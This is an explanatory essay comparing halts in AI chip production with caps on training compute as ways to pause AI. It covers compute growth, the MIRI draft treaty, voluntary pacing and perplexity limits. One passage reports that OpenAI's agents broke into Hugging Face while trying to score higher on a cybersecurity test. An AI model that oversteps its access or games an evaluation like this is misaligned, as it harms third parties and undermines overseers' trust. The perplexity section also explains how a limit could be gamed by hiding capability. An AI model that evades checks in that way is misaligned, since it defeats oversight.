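# Halting AI chip production and capping training runs compared as ways to pause AI

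## What each kind of pause stops and what it leaves running

Companies train modern AI systems on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Systems trained with more computing power, or compute, have generally been more capable. The chips are also physical objects that can be counted, and only a handful of factories make the best ones. So people who want to pause AI progress, whether to allow time for safety research or to let institutions catch up, tend to focus on limiting compute.

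A production halt stops the making of new AI chips, while everybody keeps using the chips they already have. Governments could choose to impose one as AI policy, or a war or a shortage of materials could cause one, which would make it a supply shock. Under a training cap, factories keep making chips, but a rule forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Others think both pauses miss what matters most, the compute that AI companies spend on research. This disagreement is partly about politics, but much of it is about where the chips go and how companies use them.

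### From the fab to the data center

An AI chip's processor is made in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins it to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *Data Insights* series that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the processors themselves did not. A supply shock could therefore begin in packaging or memory rather than at the fabs that make the processors.

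After packaging, the chips go into servers, which are then installed in data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between when Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, books a sale and when the chip goes live. So if production halted, chips already on their way would keep reaching data centers for some months.

Expanding the chain takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that a major fab upgrade takes about two years and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives about two years for building a one-gigawatt data center.

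The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where the unit is one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Who uses the stock, and for what

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably accounted for less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for 10% to 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The rest of the world's AI chips serve smaller developers, other cloud customers and jobs such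 as choosing which advertisements to show.

An AI developer divides its compute first between serving customers and research. Serving customers is inference, which means running a trained model. Research compute covers experiments, final training runs and the AI agents that companies now use as automated researchers. Running these agents is also inference, so inference and research compute overlap, and the overlap seems to be growing fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

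According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research than OpenAI does. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research also took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

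Most of AI companies' research compute does not go into final training runs, which produce the models they release. Before a final run, companies run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that final runs accounted for roughly $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute in 2024, which is the source of the often-repeated 10% figure. Its original analysis left out the "derisking runs" that OpenAI used to prepare for the final ones.

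A newer estimate, from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), is broadly similar. The paper compares the research compute spending that two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed when they went public with the estimated cost of training the models each had released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that model family from the final runs lowers the share to about 12%.

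These figures are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations performed. OpenAI is also the only frontier developer in the comparison, and its figure is for 2024. But if final runs take about a tenth of research compute, and research takes half of a developer's total, then final runs use about a twentieth of the developer's compute. The final runs of all five leading developers would together use perhaps 2% or 3% of the world's stock. A training cap limits only that small share, while a production halt limits the growth of the whole stock.

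### What exactly each pause forbids

A pure production halt stops the production of new AI chips but doesn't restrict the use of existing ones. Once the last chips in the pipeline are in use, the total stock stays constant or shrinks slowly as chips fail.

Training runs could keep growing after chip production halts. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though companies often don't disclose these numbers and larger runs may well exist. The largest known data center holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it worked on one job for three months at 30% of peak speed, it would perform about 3.5×10^27 FLOP, or seven times Grok 4. That run would need no new chips, but the existing ones would be unavailable for other work during those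 three months.

A training cap, in its pure form, prohibits any training run above a certain number of FLOP and restricts nothing else. Its effect depends almost entirely on that number, and proposals differ widely. A cap at the size of today's largest runs would only stop runs from growing. Every run developers have done so far would remain legal, and experiments would be barely affected because most are smaller than final runs. A cap far below today's largest runs would prohibit large experiments and prevent developers from repeating their largest past runs. They could keep operating their existing models, but any new model would have to be much weaker or come from much better methods.

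| | Production halt | Cap at today's largest runs | Cap far below today's largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Stop, after some months of late deliveries | Continue | Continue |
| Final runs | Any size the existing chips can manage | No larger than today's | Small ones only |
| Experiments | Legal, on a fixed stock | Legal, on a growing stock | Small ones only, on a growing stock |
| Inference | Legal, on a fixed stock | Legal and growing | Legal and growing |
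| Algorithmic progress | Continues without extra chips | Continues with extra chips | Continues, without tests at large scale |

Real proposals usually combine several measures. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a regime in which states ban training above a threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Inference on existing models stays legal. Barnett limits training because it is easier to detect than inference, since a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The regime also restricts research because a cap alone lets algorithmic progress continue. The blogger felipecalerof makes the same criticism of caps in *How should you slow down AI progress if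 it becomes necessary?*, but adds that some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. For example, training a model to reason step by step would have achieved little on the small models of 2019, however many experiments researchers had run.

### How fast chips, runs and software are growing

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Its earlier estimate was that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The slowdown fits Epoch AI's sales data, which show that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Sales growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The stock accumulates from these sales, so if they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth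 will settle near the same rate.

Individual developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the total. During a production halt, a rich company could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for existing chips, since more than half of the stock is outside the five leading developers. It would have to pay for chips that are also needed to serve customers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output seems to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply it.

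The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown faster than the stock of chips. For language models, it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of four to six. This can't continue forever, but it can continue for some time if developers give training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI thought, before the latest sales figures, that it could last one or two more years. It is less clear whether the fivefold trend still holds. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

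The last factor is software, for which the estimates are least reliable. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Its growth is called algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for most of it. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. Barnett notes that published estimates of this growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

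The two ends of that range measure slightly different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated how fast the cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score falls. It looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, divided out the falling price of hardware, and arrived at about 3 times a year. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is about training. For each level of capability, it picked out the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, fitted a line through them, and then averaged the slopes using subjective weights. The result is a catch-up rate, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it is possible and often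 know roughly how to do it.

The February essay's best guess falls between these, at 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though its author says the guess could change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower estimate of about 4× a year, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made in 2025. The estimates vary because few companies publish their training compute, benchmarks stop being informative once AI models ace them, and some of the statistical models assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date. That last assumption is false, and correcting it might reduce one well-known estimate of the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

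Some software improvements help much more in large training runs. Epoch AI discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Some measured software progress may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as runs grow, rather than from new ideas. If so, any pause that keeps runs from growing would also slow measured software progress. The size of that slowdown is unknown. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

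### A two-year pause in numbers

As an example, suppose that a pause lasts two years, that the compute stock would otherwise have grown by a factor of *h* = 2.5 each year (from the sales trend), and that software efficiency grows by a factor of *s* = 10 each year (the best guess above).

The usual rough measure of capability is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Assume first that training runs keep pace with the stock. With no pause, effective compute then grows over the two years by

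*h*² × *s*² = 6.25 × 100 = 625.

If chip production stops and developers keep giving training the same share of a fixed stock of chips, training compute stays constant. Software keeps improving, so effective compute still grows by a factor of *s*² = 100. A training cap set at the size of today's largest runs also holds training compute constant, so effective compute grows by the same factor. On this accounting, either pause leaves developers with 6.25 times less effective compute than they would otherwise have had.

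Measured in time, the effect is modest. Progress during either pause runs at a fraction

log *s* / (log *h* + log *s*)

of its normal speed, which is about 72% here. Two years of pause deliver about 17 months of ordinary progress, so the world gains 7 months. If *s* is only 3, the gain is 11 months. If *s* is 60, it is a little over 4. Letting unpaused runs grow fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, in place of *h* raises the gain at *s* = 10 to about 10 months, and it does so for both pauses alike.

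A cap far below today's largest runs breaks the tie. With a cap 100 times lower, developers need software that is 100 times better before a new model can match the best existing one, and at *s* = 10 that takes exactly the two years. The low cap would use up the whole pause just getting back to the starting point. (If *s* is 60, developers are back in a little over a year.)

The tie between a production halt and a cap at today's size depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Training compute could still grow under a production halt, because developers can shift chips from customers and experiments to a bigger final run, or rent them from someone else. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, a developer could make one roughly ten times larger by temporarily suspending its experiments. A cap prevents this, but the chip stock still grows 6.25-fold in two years, and all of the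 new chips can go to experiments, automated researchers and customers. The example also assumes that *s* is the same in both pauses, but if more experiments produce better software, *s* should be higher under the cap.

The pauses also end differently. When a training cap lifts, developers can immediately use the chips made during the cap for much larger runs, whereas after a production halt, manufacturers still have to make those additional chips. The formula has no term for the overhang, which is the jump in capability that developers could make quickly if a restriction ended.

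## The case for capping training runs

Supporters of a training cap accept that chips would keep accumulating, because chips are only dangerous if somebody uses them to make or run a dangerous model. They think governments have the best chance of intervening at the training stage. A cap would stop developers from creating more dangerous models, while people could keep using existing ones.

### Why restrict training

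Barnett argues that governments will have a much harder job if they wait until a dangerous model exists, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on just a few. They would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model and find every copy of it. The weights of the best open models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training, take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

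Large training clusters are also hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, heat and power lines. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

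A cap would do less economic damage than most alternatives, at least at first. AI companies could keep selling access to models they have already trained, and chip makers could stay in business. Customers would lose future improvements but keep the tools they rely on.

Scher and colleagues would prefer a rule that limits what models can do, regardless of how much compute went into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate. The paper compares a compute cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

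### From an open letter to a draft treaty

The best-known early call for a cap was an open letter from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly.

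The leading labs didn't adopt the pause. It would also have been hard to enforce, because an inspector can't measure whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4."

A statement published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. In November, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty as one way to put such a prohibition into practice. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so their plan starts with both countries.

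### How the MIRI agreement would work

The United States and China would form an executive council, in which each could veto decisions, and would try to bring in nearly every other country. A technical body would handle the daily work of inspections and approvals. The central rules concern the size of training runs:

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
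| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with rare exemptions | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

(The times assume low-precision arithmetic at half of the chips' peak speed.)

This is a very low cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times the cap, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose such a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better software will make a training run of any given size produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

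By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and released the weights of many of them, which governments can't take back. The draft therefore permits the use of these models but prohibits anyone from training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This second limit covers post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text during a long first stage called pretraining.

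For a run in the middle band, the developer would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Both American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the data center. The run could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could stop it midway if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

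A cap on training runs won't work if developers can train on chips that inspectors don't know about. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cheater with a cluster that small would need two years to complete a training run of the prohibited size. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are.

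Inspectors would then have to tell training apart from inference. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could effectively restrict a cluster to inference. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and sabotage or military strikes on their AI hardware as a last resort.

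The agreement would have serious drawbacks even if it worked as planned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think racing toward superintelligence would be worse in this last respect too, because it might leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

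### Why it tracks chip production instead of stopping it

The draft would let factories keep making AI chips, but inspectors would track each chip from fabrication until it is installed in a monitored data center. This is feasible because so few companies make the key components. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

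Scher and colleagues regard a complete ban on chip production as the fallback if tracking turns out to be infeasible, since smugglers can't divert chips that nobody makes. But if monitoring works, additional chips do little harm, and a ban would lose the benefits of using them for permitted work. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that production had stopped.

The strongest argument for halting chip production concerns what the paper calls breakout time, which is how long a country that abandoned the agreement would need to build superintelligence. A country with AI chips already in its data centers might not need long. If governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, rebuilding could take a decade or more. The paper still concludes that this extra safety isn't clearly worth shutting off all AI chips. That delay also depends on removing the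 existing chips, which a production halt alone would leave in place. Supporters of a cap see this as a major weakness of relying on a production halt, because 100,000 existing H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three hours.

Even so, the draft contains several limits on new chips:

- Any factory where inspectors can't track production would have to stop making AI chips until they can.
- The executive council could limit total annual production, allowing enough to replace aging chips and a "modest expansion for approved applications".
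- Research into better AI chips, or better ways of making them, would come under the research restrictions.
- Sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole executive council, even between member countries.

The second of these could matter most, because an annual limit that allowed only replacements and a modest expansion would end most of the growth in the compute stock. The council wouldn't have to set such a limit, but if it did, the most detailed proposal for a training cap would come close to a production halt as well. The limit's stated purpose is to prevent a country from building up enough capacity to break out quickly. The proposal therefore partly reflects the worry about chips accumulating behind a cap, although it treats this as a secondary problem.

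### Voluntary limits in 2026

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI agreement. AI companies have tried much smaller measures, usually called "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when AIs above a certain capability level arrive. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

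Anthropic went further on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic denies that any incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

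This measure is much weaker than a cap because it binds one company and doesn't limit the size of the eventual run. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. It also doesn't reflect support for a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants to slow down instead, with legislation that includes pacing.

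A six-week delay still hurts a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind, so it is hard for any company to wait much longer alone. Outsiders also have no agreed way to check a voluntary delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already made this criticism of earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

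#### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has suggested a shared measure that could serve this purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

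−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.69 means about 50%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for that is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The passage, quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), gives no number for the first limit, although Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

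OpenAI may not be far from that range. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. But the measurements come from a small set of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artifact.

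The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP cap is that governments wouldn't have to keep lowering the threshold as software improves. The limit would still apply to a model that reached it with half the compute.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, points out that a developer could make a model's perplexity score worse without making the model less useful. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z turns up in the test text, yet the model could still be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to notice, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would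 be unclear even to an honest auditor, such as a company that switches to a different training objective for ordinary reasons.

Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring perplexity per character would correct for that, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test set.

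Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies could keep discovering better training methods while they waited, without using them in a large run. Those methods would be ready to use or steal when the limit ended. Companies could also continue post-training. The AI Futures Project still considers the proposal good, though less good than other ways of pacing AI. It would establish a real standard, and companies could add further limits later.

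### What a cap leaves free

Critics of caps object that developers can make AI more capable without a bigger training run. OpenAI's own figures support this objection, since perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's progress between those models came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have prevented very little of that progress.

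A FLOP cap can do better on this point, depending on what it counts. The MIRI draft counts every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including the reinforcement learning that developers use to produce reasoning models. Its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would rule out large post-training runs on existing models, and its main cap is low enough to stop large experiments too. Researchers could still find better methods through small experiments, and developers could still get more out of existing models by running them for longer or in larger numbers.

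To address the first problem, the draft would prohibit or control research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on ways of training across many scattered clusters. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Progress can also come in jumps that no schedule of falling thresholds would account for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

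Enforcement would mean monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, based on the roughly 2,700 contributors listed for six major models and an allowance for companies that don't publish names. Only a few hundred of them may be critical to frontier development. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. These measures might catch a large secret program, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. States might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified projects. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only on the grounds that it is necessary.

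Restrictions on human researchers also do little about AI systems that can do research. If existing models can speed up AI development, a regime has to monitor inference too. Inspectors could look for prohibited work or check that chips run only approved models. Both would require access to every cluster big enough to run a dangerous model, and such a cluster might have only a few chips. Barnett warns that this could be prohibitively difficult. As a last resort, governments could have the chips shut down, but people would lose the AI services that a cap is supposed to preserve.

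So a cap can cause little disruption only if existing models are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs weren't obviously capable enough to substantially help people create superintelligence. That judgment is already dated, because the use of coding agents inside OpenAI has since soared, and Larsen and colleagues now find it plausible that post-training alone could turn current models into superhuman AI researchers. The MIRI draft might still block that route if the post-training required more than 10^23 FLOP, but a cap on pretraining alone would not. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, concludes that limiting AI research is crucial, and prefers to cap the compute used for that research.

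## The case that stopping chip supply is the stronger brake

Experiments, automated researchers, training runs and customers all use the same chips. If factories stop making new ones, a developer that wants more compute for research has to take it from its customers or get it from another company. A training cap at the size of today's largest runs limits only final training runs, which use a small share of the world's chips, so developers can keep adding chips for everything else.

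How much compute a halt leaves in the world depends heavily on when it happens. If the compute stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of today's stock is less than a year old, so a halt a year ago would have left the world with 40% of the compute it has now. A halt a year from now would leave it with 2.5 times today's stock.

Few people have argued for a production halt in its own right. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, an early forum post, asked whether AI would arrive later if production of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI, fell by 95% for a few years. The post left the question open because AI labs might have been spending much more on researchers than on hardware. That reason for doubt is weaker now that leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on compute.

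Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, makes the fullest case in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), which proposes a complete halt to making and selling new AI chips for data centers that train models. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, favors a variant that would replace today's chips with less flexible ones. Most other discussions treat a halt as a fallback, as the MIRI draft does, or as a side effect of a war that nobody recommends. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips through international agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it.

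### Watching factories instead of computations

Inspectors enforcing a training cap must find out how chips are being used, while those enforcing a production halt only need to check whether factories are still making them. Knaan Harpaz says it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab".

Intelligence services can probably find big data centers, but inspectors would still have to tell whether the chips inside were being used for training or inference.

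The second half is better supported. Chip factories (fabs) print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *AI breakout time*, a forum post about enforcing a pause, puts their price at about $400 million each and points out that sales of that size are much easier to trace than sales of $40,000 chips. According to Knaan Harpaz, a fab costs over $20 billion, takes years to build and draws gigawatts of power. The power figure looks exaggerated, since all of TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of just under 3 gigawatts. Even so, nobody is likely to build a secret fab soon.

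Fairly ordinary methods could therefore verify a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. If the fab stays open, inspectors could visit to check how many chips it makes or whether it makes only approved designs.

Most fabs would have to stay open, because they also make processors for phones, cars and much else. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, but about 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. So inspectors might do better to watch the plants that do this packaging and make this memory. Controls on ASML alone would work slowly, since fabs could keep using the machines they already have.

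A halt would also affect developers who would ignore a training rule, because every developer needs chips. This is central to Knaan Harpaz's argument, which starts from the estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three to fifteen months. However careful the leading labs are, an equally capable open model will soon follow, and anyone can strip out its safeguards. Rules for a handful of companies can't prevent that.

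The argument is strongest when developers don't yet have many chips. A defiant developer with a large cluster could keep using it, and a defiant country with its own fabs, most obviously China, could keep making chips. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, reports in *Building the Pause Button* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make AI processors without EUV machines. These processors are about three years behind TSMC's, and many are defective. If the United States and its allies stopped production alone, China would gradually catch up.

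Knaan Harpaz thinks China might agree to a joint halt, because a country losing a race benefits from freezing the gap before it grows. That is plausible, but the freeze would also preserve the American lead in installed chips, which may appeal less to Chinese leaders.

### Production quotas and inference-only chips

The most detailed plan for limiting production comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Their main goal is to prevent training runs above a threshold, and production quotas are one of eleven mechanisms they combine for that purpose. The quotas would work roughly as follows:

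- Governments define a high-performance AI chip by its computing power, memory speed or benchmark results.
- Producing countries agree on a global limit and divide it among themselves, and each then sets quotas for its own manufacturers.
- Manufacturers need a license to produce more than a set amount.
- They record every batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors compare the records with factory output and shipments.
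- A company that exceeds its quota or falsifies its records faces fines, the loss of its license or a ban on buying essential equipment.

Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the idea partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much legitimate users will probably need, and from OPEC, whose members coordinate how much oil they produce. They also mention a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix of incentives and penalties for chipmakers.

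The plan doesn't specify the size of the quota. A quota of zero would halt production, one just large enough to replace worn-out chips would hold the stock constant, and a larger one would only slow its growth. Governments could also adjust the quota gradually, which they couldn't do with a closed factory. PauseAI's own list of steps for governments doesn't include production limits and relies instead on chip firmware that stops working without a license.

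Krueger has proposed two more drastic plans. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, from April 2026, goes much further than a production halt. It calls for governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back missing chips, perhaps at well above the market price.

By November, Krueger had a version that would let more of the industry keep operating. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he describes a "hardwired" pause, from a paper he wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips, which could only run approved AI models. These would gradually replace existing chips, and even a thief or smuggler couldn't use the new ones for training.

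The plan would let AI companies serve more customers, so it should cost the economy less than a full halt. But running models is a growing part of AI research. If regulators approved a good coding agent, a developer could run thousands of copies on inference-only chips and use its remaining older chips for the experiments those copies designed. Regulators would have to keep such agents off the approved list, or inspectors would have to check what the agents were working on.

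Krueger also says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The remaining 0.1% of the H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be about 13,000. Someone who gathered those in one place could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about a day, but a run the size of Grok 4 would take well over a year. So the missing chips would be a problem mainly if software had improved enough to make small runs dangerous.

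### Data center moratoriums

A moratorium on new data centers is the closest measure to a halt in chip production that has much political support. It would let chip production continue but leave companies with fewer places to install the chips. According to Krueger, the industry lost 40 of the 41 data center measures on American ballots in November 2026. Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on construction, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for one too.

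Krueger reads these ballot results as support for a pause on AI itself. He cites polls in which most Americans favor a pause. The polls are better evidence than the ballots, since people also vote against data centers because of power bills or because they don't want one nearby.

He still thinks moratoriums aren't enough, and he is probably right, because a ban in one place sends data centers somewhere else. Epoch AI similarly argues that if high energy prices stopped projects in Europe and Asia, the United States might eventually absorb them. A US moratorium could push projects abroad, but it would probably still slow the total buildout somewhat, because good sites with grid connections are scarce.

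Companies could also replace old chips in existing buildings with newer, faster ones, unless the moratorium covered upgrades. Any chips they couldn't install would pile up in warehouses until the moratorium ended. In that respect, a moratorium is closer to a training cap than to a production halt.

### What a war over Taiwan would remove

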